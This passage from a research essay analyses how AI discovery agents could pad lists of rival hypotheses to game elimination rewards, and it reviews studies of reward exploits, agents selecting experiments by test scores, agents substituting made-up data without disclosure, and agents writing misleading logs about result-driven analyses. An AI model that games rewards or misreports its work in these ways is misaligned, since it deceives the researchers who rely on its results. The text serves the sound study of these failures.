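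Under the formula, the agent earns more for ruling out a doomed rival if the scorer finds that rival plausible. A careful scorer would give almost no weight to an absurd explanation, such as the phase of the moon, so ruling it out would earn almost nothing. A stuck flow controller is better padding because it looks plausible to someone who hasn't seen the agent's files. Even if the scorer's probabilities match the agent's, the agent can still earn a reward for learning facts about valves or particle sizes that don't affect the chemist's decision.

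### Padding without intent

An agent can learn to pad the list without understanding its scoring rule. Suppose a model writes three drafts of the catalyst list, with zero, two and six doomed faults, for no particular reason. The longest draft scores highest under the entropy rule. Training that reinforces the highest-scoring drafts will make long lists more common, and after many rounds the model may write them routinely.

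Some discovery systems select by score without changing the model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for mathematical constructions. A language model varies some of the better-scoring programs, code runs and scores the new ones, and the highest scorers become the basis for the next round. An error in the scoring code can therefore affect every later round.

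Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found this in logs of similar searches. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The top-scoring program got five times the baseline score by scheduling only three of them, and the scorer accepted it. In the worst run, the 69 top-ranked programs all used the same exploit, although their code differed. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, that search method's apparent fivefold advantage over independent sampling shrank to 2%. A search over lists of hypotheses would likewise favour a padded list if padding raised the score.

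### Tampering with the reward or gaming it

The choice of remedy depends on whether a padding agent corrupts its reward or exploits a bad one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three cases. An agent tampers with the reward function if it improperly changes how the function calculates the reward, for instance by rewriting its code. It tampers with the function's input if it changes how that input relates to the world, beyond the range the designers intended. For example, an agent rewarded for the diamonds its camera detects in a goal area can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. An agent games the reward if it leaves the function and its input alone and seeks out situations that the function overvalues.

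Everitt and colleagues analyse these cases with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from the agent's actions through the things they affect to the reward. The agent can have a reward-based reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from its actions to the reward. The list can lie on such a path if the agent writes it, but not if a chemist writes it and the agent cannot alter it. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, and the profit condition determines when it exists.

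Which label fits padding depends on what the developer intended. If the developer asked for any hypotheses the agent could think of, a stuck flow controller is a legitimate entry, and padding is gaming because the fault lies in a reward that overvalues long lists. If the instructions allowed only explanations that the agent's files had not already ruled out, adding the flow controller is input tampering because it breaks the intended link between the list and what remains unknown about the catalyst. A developer could even treat the list as part of the reward function, since it determines what counts as uncertainty. Gaming seems the best label for the ordinary case, in which the developer asks the agent to write the list and says little about what belongs on it.

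Remedies for tampering don't necessarily stop gaming. Everitt and colleagues discuss a proposal to base the reward on an agent's beliefs instead of its raw observations, so that fake pictures of diamonds would no longer help. They warn that an agent may still game such a reward by reaching beliefs that the reward function scores incorrectly. An elimination reward is already based on beliefs, since it is calculated from the probabilities of the hypotheses on a list, and an agent can game it in this way by listing eight hypotheses when six are already known to be false.

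In another of their remedies, the agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function, even if that function might change. If the current list of A and B counts as part of the function, the agent gains nothing by planning to add faults later. That would stop the cycle, but it wouldn't stop the agent from padding the first list.

### How padding differs from multiple testing

Statisticians have long warned about testing too many hypotheses. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Language models make this problem easier to create. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey and asked them for opposite conclusions about vitamin D and depression. Both agents used defensible methods,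 but one reported that people with more vitamin D had slightly fewer symptoms (p = 0.0006), while the other found no association (p = 0.855).

Multiple testing leads researchers to accept false claims, whereas a padding agent correctly rejects false claims that are easy to rule out and that nobody needed to test. Standard corrections for multiple testing require stronger evidence before a researcher announces a discovery, but they don't reduce the reward for a correct rejection. Fa and Culjak praise POPPER, an agent system that tests hypotheses in sequence while controlling the rate of false positives. A padded list could satisfy that kind of control perfectly, because the added hypotheses are false and the agent rejects them.

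Padding could also undermine the remedy that Fa and Culjak propose. They want every claim produced with an agent's help to come with evidence of serious attempts to refute it, including tests of alternative explanations. An agent could report that it had rejected 30 rivals to sulphur poisoning, when all 30 were equipment faults that the log had already ruled out. A reviewer who counted the rejected rivals would trust the explanation more, even though rejecting them had added no evidence for it.

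### The case for long lists

There is a good reason to reward agents for writing long lists. If the true explanation is missing from the list, the agent will confidently reach a wrong conclusion even if its experiments are perfect, and checking six valves takes little effort compared with the harm of that mistake.

The argument holds for additions that might be true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that carbon deposits covered the catalyst, and the list contains only A and B. Adding carbon deposits raises the probability that the list contains the truth from 90% to 100%. The useful measure of an addition is how much it raises that probability, given everything the list's author knows. By that measure, six faults that the log has ruled out add nothing, and neither do duplicates or finer divisions of A, which A already covers.

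An elimination reward doesn't depend on this distinction. If three hypotheses have equal weights, ruling out the third earns 0.58 bits, whether it is carbon deposits or a leaking valve. Testing for carbon takes laboratory work, such as burning off the deposits and measuring the carbon dioxide, but the agent can rule out the valve by checking one file. After subtracting the effort of each test, the agent gains more from adding the valve, even though it offers no protection.

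Some additions are unlikely but reasonable. A chemist could reasonably list a fault in the log itself, with a 1% chance of being true. If the scorer also gives it 1%, ruling it out earns only about 0.01 bits under the KL rule, so the agent gains little by adding it. The argument for long lists therefore supports including unlikely explanations at honest probabilities, but it doesn't justify rewarding length.

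Longer lists from language models may also contain fewer distinct hypotheses than they appear to. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models the full text of published papers and asked for new hypotheses that would extend the work. They used a diversity score to estimate how many of the hypotheses were effectively distinct. Ten hypotheses from one model counted as only 2.9 distinct ones for materials papers and 2.6 for biology papers. Taking ten from ten different models raised the figures only to 3.6 and 3.1. The score compares the meaning of the texts, so two similar hypotheses might still predict different results. But the models weren't rewarded for eliminating hypotheses, so the result suggests that near-duplicates can fill a list even without that incentive.

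### When padding does not pay

A large reward for the right answer can deter padding, but only if padding makes the right answer less likely. Suppose that the agent can run only one experiment, that reading the log counts as an experiment, and that a correct final answer earns R. With the clean list, the agent runs the decisive test and earns v + R. With 142 doomed rivals, it reads the log, earns 4.75v, and has to guess between A and B, so its expected total is 4.75v + R/2. Padding is therefore unprofitable if R is more than 7.5v. If reading the log doesn't use up the budget, the agent can pad the list and still run the decisive test, and no value of R will deter it.

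A fixed budget also limits the number of cycles if it covers every check that can earn the agent a reward. It doesn't limit the reward from one cycle under the entropy rule, because the agent can still add many rivals before reading any logs. The protection is stronger if the scorer uses expected information gain and every experiment has two possible answers, since each check the budget allows can then earn at most 1 bit.

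An agent would also have less reason to pad the list if each proposal took a lot of computation, but language models need little to write one. In the searches that Oved and colleagues studied, an independently written program used about 4,100 to 6,000 tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A program revised from earlier attempts used 16,000 to 39,000, because the prompt had to include some of those attempts. Georgiev and colleagues report that beating the published bound on one fairly simple mathematical problem cost a few dollars in calls to a cheap model. A sentence proposing a stuck valve should take far fewer tokens than a program, so c is unlikely to reach 0.58v unless the developer adds a penalty for each proposal.

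## What automated discovery systems have shown so far

No known published experiment has shown an AI agent padding its own list of rival hypotheses to collect a reward for ruling them out. To show this directly, researchers would have to let an agent write the list, reward it for ruling entries out, and compare its lists with those the same agent writes without that reward. They would also have to show that the extra entries were padding, for instance by showing that a file the agent had already read ruled them out. The existing evidence comes from systems that meet only some of these conditions.

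The closest case is AutoDiscovery, a system built mainly by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI (Agarwal, Majumder et al., 2025). Given a dataset but no research question, it proposes hypotheses, tests them by writing and running code, and returns more often to lines of inquiry whose results reverse a language model's predictions.

### How AutoDiscovery scores a hypothesis

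Each hypothesis is a sentence about how some variables in the dataset are related under stated conditions. One example, from a dataset on freshwater fish, is that neighbouring river basins in South America have more similar rates of evolution than distant ones.

In the main experiments, the system used separate instances of the same model, GPT-4o, for several jobs. One planned an experiment, another stated a hypothesis predicting its outcome, and others wrote the code, analysed the output and reviewed the work. Another supplied the beliefs that determined the reward.

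To measure the model's prior, the system shows it only the hypothesis and asks 30 times whether it is true, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. It then runs the experiment and asks another 30 times with the results in the prompt. Let n be the number of questions in each round, and let k₁ and k₂ be the number of "true" answers before and after the experiment. The system represents the model's belief as a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1, and counts each answer as one observation:

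prior = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

posterior = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

Agarwal and colleagues define Bayesian surprise as the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior, but the search's reward doesn't depend on the size of that divergence. The reward is 1 if the mean of Beta(a, b), which is a/(a + b), crosses 0.5 or lands exactly on it, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before the experiment, so the prior mean is 25/32, or 0.78. If it answers "true" only three times out of 30 afterwards, the posterior mean is 28/62, or 0.45, and the reward is 1. If it answers "true" nine times, the posterior mean is 34/62, or 0.55, and the reward is 0, even though most of the new answers were "false". A hypothesis that the model initially favours earns the reward only if the two counts of "true" answers total 30 or less.

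The system adds the two rounds together because the model doesn't reliably weigh old beliefs against new evidence. In a later check, Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether health is a strong predictor of lifespan, and its answers gave a probability of 0.96. When they then showed it 25 statements in favour and 25 against, the probability fell to 0.51, as though the earlier belief had no effect.

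A rival hypothesis that is bound to fail earns nothing under this rule if the model already expects it to fail, because the model answers "false" both times. But the model gives its prior without seeing the system's earlier findings. If a stuck flow controller sounds likely to a model that hasn't seen the reactor log, ruling it out earns the full reward.

### The search and its results

AutoDiscovery decides what to investigate next with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs made familiar. Each hypothesis is a node in a tree, and each new one branches off from a hypothesis the system has already tested. The search favours nodes with a high value of

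average reward in the branch + C · √(2 log N(parent) / N(node))

Here N is the number of visits, and the constant C sets how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely visited. After the search chooses a node, the model reads every experiment and result between that node and the root, then writes a new hypothesis. The hypothesis's reward of 0 or 1 counts towards the average of every node above it, so the search gives more of its budget to branches that have produced surprises. The system also limits how many hypotheses can branch directly from one node, and raises that limit as visits accumulate.

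Agarwal and colleagues compared the tree search with four simpler search methods on 21 datasets from subjects such as biology, economics, finance and behavioural science. Each method was limited to 500 hypotheses per dataset. The tree search found 5% to 29% more hypotheses that were surprising, and it did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. When they replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the tree search no longer outperformed a search that always followed the highest-scoring branch.

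More of the surprises were refutations than confirmations, so AutoDiscovery often earned its reward when the data failed to support a hypothesis that the model had predicted they would support. Because every hypothesis used up one of the 500 tests, AutoDiscovery couldn't earn more by making its list longer, only by testing hypotheses whose results were more likely to contradict the model's predictions.

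To see whether the model's measure of surprise matched people's judgments, the team recruited raters with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field. Three people rated each of 1,620 hypotheses, which came from searches guided by four rewards. In the table, the first reward is the reversal rule described above, and the other three come from asking the model directly. All ratings run from 0 to 1.

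| Reward guiding the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprised | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model finds the hypothesis interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model finds the hypothesis useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The first column is fairly good evidence that reversals in the model's answers track what people find surprising, but weaker evidence of expert opinion. Agarwal and colleagues call the raters domain experts, but recruited them from broad fields such as engineering and natural science, and the median rater spent 20 minutes on a set of 20 hypotheses. The overall figure of 0.67 is also higher than the figures for raters with low, medium and high familiarity with the subject (0.64, 0.66 and 0.62), so it can't be a simple average of them.

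The last two columns are more relevant to padding. Raters found the hypotheses about equally interesting and useful whichever reward had guided the search, even though rewarding surprise produced far more surprises.

### Surprises that earlier findings had already explained

The proposing model receives earlier results from its branch, but the scoring model's prior doesn't take them into account. Suppose AutoDiscovery is given records from many catalyst runs. The scoring model rates it likely that cleaner feed gas makes catalysts last longer, but the data show that it doesn't, so the system earns a reward of 1. It can then test the same claim separately for large reactors, winter runs and runs above 400 °C. Because the scoring model receives only the new claim each time, it again rates a benefit from cleaner gas as likely, and each negative result earns another 1. Most of these tests draw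 distinctions that are trivial to a chemist deciding whether to buy cleaner gas.

This is a slightly different form of the unearned bonus D(r‖q) from the previous section. The proposer's probabilities, r, reflect the first result, but the scorer's, q, don't.

Such variants are easy to produce. AutoDiscovery's instructions encourage the model to look at subsets of the data to create new contexts for hypotheses. Agarwal and colleagues also wrote a conventional program that split a dataset into up to a million subsets and ran standard statistical tests on them in under ten minutes. Many of its results amounted to a single finding because they repeated one relationship between the same variables in different subsets.

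In a follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) measured how many surprises depended on the scoring model lacking the system's earlier results. Before asking for the prior, they showed the model the 25 most similar hypotheses the system had already tested, with their results. They measured belief on a graded scale from 0 to 1 and counted a surprise whenever the average moved by at least 0.3.

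In runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, an average of 85 were surprising under the old prior. The informed prior reduced that number by a net 32, or about 37%. About 46 surprises disappeared, and about 14 new ones appeared where the earlier findings had moved the prior away from the eventual result. The team tried several ways of informing the prior and kept the one that removed the most surprises, which may make 37% a slight overestimate. But showing the model the entire history removed 28 surprises, and a separate memory system removed 23.5, so the effect doesn't depend on one method.

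The team also asked specialists in neuroscience and social science to judge 50 hypotheses in each field, with access to the five most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. AutoDiscovery had counted 44 of the neuroscience hypotheses as surprising, and the specialists judged that earlier findings were informative about 13 of them (29.5%). In social science the figure was 8 of 32 (25%), for a total of only 21 hypotheses. The paper doesn't give the number of specialists or how often they agreed. Its introduction describes these hypotheses as "substantially implied" by earlier findings, which is a stronger claim than the specialists' judgement that the findings were informative. The judgements support the view that AutoDiscovery overcounted surprises under the old prior, but they can't confirm the size of the effect.

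### Why correcting the reward did not help

As a remedy, Agarwal and colleagues rewarded the search only for hypotheses that remained surprising under the informed prior. That change alone barely affected the number of such hypotheses. In other versions of the search, it helped only sometimes.

A likely reason is that the reward has little influence on the hypotheses. It determines which branch the search expands, but the search picks at random from hypotheses the model has already written for that branch. If several of those are versions of one finding, a better reward can make the search less likely to expand the branch but can't remove the repeated versions.

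The team got better results by changing how the system picked each hypothesis. The revised system rejected a candidate if earlier findings moved the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, favoured the candidates least similar to what it had already tested, and removed near-duplicates during the search instead of only at the end. These changes raised the number of hypotheses that stayed surprising by 30.6%, or about 41 in a run of 500. About half of that gain came from removing duplicates. Compared with a standard search that also removed them, the improvement was 13.4%, or about 21 hypotheses.

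In the follow-up, a scorer gave too much reward because it ignored what the proposer had already learned, as the derivation predicts. The follow-up doesn't show a model learning to seek the excess reward, because AutoDiscovery uses its reward only to steer the search and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The published instructions for proposing experiments also call for creative and interesting ideas without mentioning the reward. Researchers have trained other models on related rewards, to propose problems in self-play and to gather information.

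Replacing the reward did not reduce the redundant hypotheses, which is some evidence that reward-seeking was not their main cause. A more likely cause is that language models tend to repeat themselves, as they did when Bisht and colleagues asked for new hypotheses without offering any reward.

AutoDiscovery's reward also differs from an elimination reward because the system scores each hypothesis separately as true or false, so its hypotheses don't compete for a fixed total of probability. Adding the hypothesis of a stuck flow controller wouldn't change the scores for particle growth and sulphur poisoning. The system therefore can't show whether an agent would exploit equal weights or the higher entropy of a longer list.

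### Choosing experiments by their test scores

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine learning projects, choose which of their many experiments to report, and write papers. The researchers invented a task in which a program must classify sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, so that the systems could not rely on remembered results.

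Machine learning researchers normally develop a method on training and validation data, then evaluate the final version once on separate test data. If they choose among many methods by test score, the winner's score partly reflects luck. Both systems have an internal scorer that selects the most promising experiment and has access to the test results.

Luo and colleagues collected five experiments from each of 20 projects, chosen so that the training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. They then made a second version in which they reversed the order of the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst test score. Each system's scorer made 200 choices from each version. A scorer that ignored the test data would have chosen the same way both times.

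| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

This is strong evidence that both scorers rely on test results, especially the one in The AI Scientist v2. A system built this way can report inflated results without intent to mislead, just as a search that selects by score could favour padded lists. The test shows a scorer favouring the wrong experiments, but because the researchers supplied all five, it doesn't show a proposer learning to produce more such experiments.

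There was less sign of agents seeking flattering scores in the study's other tests. When the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a selection, regardless of their difficulty. But The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets when the prompt included the best previous score on each one. The easiest group made up 47% of its choices with those scores in the prompt, compared with 18% without them.

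The researchers also offered two equally valid measures of accuracy and added errors to the test labels so that one measure would look worse. They found no evidence that either system deliberately reported the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended heavily on which measure the prompt mentioned first. Simple biases like this can look strategic, so anyone who finds padding in an agent's list of hypotheses would need to check whether the same entries appear without the reward.

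Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or made-up data, and their papers didn't always disclose it. In three runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy on a task where deliberate label errors should have limited accuracy to 70% or 80%. Readers would have trouble spotting such problems. An automated reviewer that saw only the finished papers identified the study's four kinds of flaw with 51% accuracy, about as well as guessing. With the logs and code it reached 74%, although the researchers had planted some of the flaws.

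### Significant results from data with no effects

More recent agents search for favourable results when a prompt encourages them to. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated a trial of an employment support programme with 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme. The data included nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, measured after six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any outcome.

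The researchers told each agent that a team needed a "compelling, defensible finding" for its next study and invited it to explore the data. The agent could choose the outcome, the date, the group of participants and the details of the statistical model. An analysis fixed in advance would produce a significant result about 5% of the time, but the four agents in the study reported one between 54% of the time (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% (GPT-6-Luna). GPT-6.1-Sol reported one 88% of the time.

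Trying every outcome probably isn't enough to explain the highest figure, 98%. Nine outcomes at two dates allow 18 basic tests. If those tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance about 60% of the time, and reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests. GPT-6-Luna presumably also tried different subgroups and models.

When the researchers ran programs the system had written for the same kind of trial on new datasets with no effect, the programs gave a significant result only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The programs were therefore sound, and the false findings came from choosing an analysis after seeing its result.

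Gunsilius and colleagues confirmed this by resetting the agent and rerunning it on random subsets of the data. The agent chose its original analysis again 10.1% of the time when that analysis looked at least as significant on the subset as it had at first, and 0.31% of the time when it looked less significant. Correcting the results for this difference reduced the rate of false findings to 5.1%. The researchers also replaced the real treatments in data from three published economics studies with shuffled or imaginary ones, and GPT-6-Luna still reported a significant result in 97% of cases.

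An agent's own account of its choices can be misleading. In another test, the researchers asked GPT-6-Luna to find the most compelling result on immigration and public support for welfare. It ran the same analysis on six measures of support and chose the one with the "clearest negative estimate", but wrote in its log that the extra analyses were not "result-driven". It chose that analysis again in 79 of 500 runs on subsets of the data where the result looked at least as significant as before, compared with 32 of 500 runs on the other subsets.

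This behaviour varies between models and tasks. When the researchers asked for the most statistically compelling result from a well-known dataset on minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the numbers looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis.

These agents chose a hypothesis because they could see that the data would reject it, as padding also requires. The hypothesis was that the programme had no effect on a particular outcome. But the agents were following a request for a compelling finding, and the researchers neither rewarded them for eliminating hypotheses nor trained them on the result. Each agent also reported only one finding, so it had no list to lengthen. The hypotheses they rejected were true, so this was a form of multiple testing, not padding.

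## Giving the proposing and the scoring to different agents

A developer can make padding harder by dividing the work so that the agent that lists the rival hypotheses isn't rewarded for ruling them out. In the catalyst investigation, the work consists of proposing the rivals, weighting them, choosing the experiment, declaring a rival eliminated and computing the reward. Each of these tasks could go to a different agent or to a person.

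### What each split prevents

The table starts from one agent that makes all five decisions and earns an elimination reward. Each row moves one decision to someone with no stake in that reward. The entries follow from the scoring rules, not from experiments.

| Decision moved | Padding it stops | Padding it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rivals | All three forms, so far as the elimination reward caused them | Repetitive or weak rivals that the new proposer writes for its own reasons |
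| Weighting the rivals | Duplicates, under the KL rule, if the new weigher recognises them; doomed rivals, if it has read the log | Trivial distinctions; all three forms, if the developer rewards the number eliminated |
| Choosing the experiment | Doomed rivals and trivial distinctions that need their own test, if the designer works on the chemist's question | Duplicates, which a decisive test eliminates anyway; all three forms, if the designer follows the padded list |
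| Declaring a rival eliminated | None, though it stops false reports of elimination | All three forms, because the rivals really do fail |
| Computing the reward | None, though it stops tampering with the formula | All three forms, because the formula itself favours long lists |

Independent checks on the eliminations and arithmetic catch dishonest reports, but an agent can pad its list of rivals without reporting anything false. If it lists a stuck flow controller, for example, the log rules that out and the agent earns bits under the formula for a real elimination.

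A proposer who pads the list can influence even an independent designer's choice of experiment, because the padding changes what the designer is uncertain about. If six equally weighted faults are listed alongside A and B, a designer who maximises expected information gain still reads the log before running the decisive test.

Having a different agent write the rival hypotheses helps the most, because the original agent can't pad a list it can't change. But the new agent needs a reason to write good rivals, and it will adapt to whatever the developer rewards.

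### Choosing a reward for the proposer

Suppose one model now writes the catalyst list and another designs the experiments. A useful list would have three entries: grown particles (A), sulphur poisoning (B) and carbon deposits. The figures in this example are invented.

If the proposer earns a fixed amount per rival, it still has a reason to pad its list. Thirty equipment faults earn ten times as much as the useful list of three, and writing them takes almost no effort.

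Rewarding only the rivals that survive testing removes the gain from proposing faults that testing will rule out, but it favours rivals too vague to test. Suppose the proposer adds "operating conditions were unfavourable" to A and B, and the scorer gives each of the three a third of the probability. The vague rival predicts nothing about particle size, so the scorer gives enlarged particles a 50% chance of appearing if it is true. An image of enlarged particles then raises A to 60% and cuts B to about 7%, but leaves the vague rival at 33%, as would an image without enlarged particles. Six independent tests of this kind would all have to favour A before the vague rival fell below 5%, and its probability need not fall at all if the proposer may reinterpret it after each result.

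The developer could instead reward the proposer for rivals that are hard to settle. Suppose the designer drafts eight experiments for each rival, and the proposer earns the fraction that fail to settle it, or nothing if all eight fail. The stuck flow controller earns 0 because all eight experiments include the log, which settles it. The vague rival also earns 0, because no experiment settles it. Sulphur poisoning, which six of the eight experiments settle, earns 0.25. The proposer could earn 0.875 with "the particles grew, but only where sulphur had loosened them, unless the feed was wet or the reactor had passed 400 °C", if only one experiment settles it. This reward discourages rivals that are easily ruled out or untestable, but it encourages needless complexity.

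A developer could also use a proposer that isn't rewarded, such as a chemist or a model whose weights don't change. This removes the incentive to pad the list of hypotheses, though Bisht and colleagues found that unrewarded models still repeat themselves.

### Self-play and the reward for difficulty

The best measurements of how a reward changes a proposer come from self-play training, in which one model writes problems, another tries to solve them, and both learn from the outcome. These proposers don't write rival hypotheses, so the results apply only by analogy to agents that do.

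*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,323 mathematical theorems in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every proof. For each theorem the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related problem, which the solver attempts eight times. The problem scores 0 if every attempt fails or if it is among the easiest 30% in its batch. Otherwise it scores 1 minus the fraction of attempts that succeed. In the paper's method, Self-Guided Self-Play, a third role, the guide, gives the problem a second score based on how relevant it is to the target theorem and how cleanly it is stated. The proposer's reward is the product of the two scores.

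When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the proposer drifted towards artificially complex problems. Nearly all of them ended up with conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems. Their conclusions also grew to almost ten times the length of the targets' conclusions. The proposer produced far more problems that the solver could solve and train on, but the solver proved fewer of the targets. The change became pronounced only after about 4 million model outputs, so it could easily have gone unnoticed in a short trial.

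The guide's effect on the final result was modest. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Showing the proposer the target theorem seems to have mattered more. When the researchers removed both the guide and the target, the extra problems gave no improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning on the target theorems alone.

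They also tried a proposer that saw the targets but never learned. It did better than ordinary training but worse than the rewarded proposer, even when the latter had no guide, because the solver kept improving and soon mastered the kinds of problem the fixed proposer wrote. A reward with a known flaw was therefore better than none. For the catalyst, the more useful lesson may be to require an explanation of how each rival hypothesis bears on the decision about feed gas.

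Bailey and colleagues watched a long trial run, noted faults in the problems, and rewrote the guide's instructions to give problems with those faults lower scores. The guide therefore protects mainly against faults they had already seen, and they expect the hardest theorems to require a guide that learns.

Systems that propose theorems have had similar trouble. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) note that the earlier system STP relied on filters to remove artificially complicated theorems, and that another, Minimo, produced longer conjectures instead of deeper ones. They propose valuing variety, measured by how many theorems lie within a few steps of one the solver can already prove. A solver that knows only closely related theorems can score much lower than one that knows the same number of more varied theorems. Likewise, thirty hypotheses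 about equipment faults would add less variety than three distinct chemical explanations, but a developer would need an agreed measure of distance between hypotheses to calculate this.

### Filtering what the proposer writes

A developer can also filter a proposer's output before using it. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with changing the rewards. In their main task, a 4-billion-parameter model writes short Python programs and, under a different prompt, predicts what they print. An optional gate admits a program to the training data only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice.

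The solver earns reward either for matching the real output or for agreement, which is the fraction of its 16 answers to a problem that are the same. The proposer earns more when the solver's answer is wrong, judged against either the real output or the output the proposer claimed. Pu and colleagues repeated the runs in a small invented language whose accepted programs always return a single whole number. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

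| Gate | Proposer's reward relies on | Solver's reward relies on | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
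| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The model improved under every reward tested when the gate was on, but every Python run collapsed when it was off. A solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer each time. A solver rewarded for the real output failed because the training data filled with programs whose output varied from run to run, so the reward no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

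Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward, but the results in the invented language narrow that claim. Solvers there that were rewarded for the real output stayed near their starting accuracy even without a gate, because the language guaranteed a single answer. The gate seems essential when a proposer can write problems with no definite answer, which is possible when writing hypotheses in English.

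Pu and colleagues also describe a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the model collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used real outputs than when it used claimed ones. They attribute this to the better-informed proposer writing cleaner problems, on which the solver's answers converged more easily, whether or not they were right. The paradox disappears with the gate on, and it concerns the speed of collapse in Python, where both runs ended near zero. In the invented language, the model with the better-informed proposer finished with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. The paradox therefore has weak support, but it is a useful warning that accurate information in one role doesn't make up for a bad reward in another.

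When Pu and colleagues let through only 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when they let through 20%, but it was 0.004 at 40%. A developer who watched only the test results would have noticed the problem late.

In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then allowed the 5% leak. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict throughout. The late leak unexpectedly did more harm than the same leak from the start, so some of this difference may be chance variation between runs.

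Even with a strict gate, the model eventually stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the training data, and progress ended once the model had used up the older programs. Loosening the gate didn't help, because the share stayed about the same with leaks of up to 20%. Pu and colleagues conclude that the supply of new problems of suitable difficulty for the solver, rather than the gate, limited progress.

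The gate's criterion also matters. Applied to the catalyst list, a gate like this one would test whether each rival makes a definite prediction. It would reject "operating conditions were unfavourable" and admit the stuck flow controller. To keep out doomed rivals, the gatekeeper would have to check whether existing records already rule them out. AutoDiscovery also gained more from filtering candidates than from changing its reward, and changing the reward alone did almost nothing.

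### Rewarding usefulness

*CompassPlay* (2026) describes an attempt to reward the proposer for writing problems that help the solver learn. Training on a problem moves the solver's weights in some direction, called the gradient. The system calculates this direction for each new problem and for a set of reference problems that represent what the solver should learn. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they conflict.

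In the coding experiments, the solver practised only on programming tasks, but the reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. The researchers compared this reward with a difficulty reward and with training only the solver.

| Reward for the proposer | Coding accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty (three runs) | 56.9% | 47.7% |
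| Usefulness (three runs) | 58.4% | 50.4% |

On mathematics, rewarding the proposer for difficulty did no better than not rewarding it. Rewarding usefulness had an encouraging but small advantage, and mathematics accuracy varied by about 3 points between runs. Calculating the directions also made each training step take 37% longer. After 69 hours of processor time, about when the difficulty runs ended, rewarding usefulness led by only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

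The theorem-proving experiments come closer to padding with duplicates. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that theorem's proof also served as the reference, so the easiest way to match the reference was to copy the theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible problems were near-copies, compared with under 1% for a proposer rewarded for difficulty. In a separate check, 77.5% of the problems were the same theorem with only the names changed.

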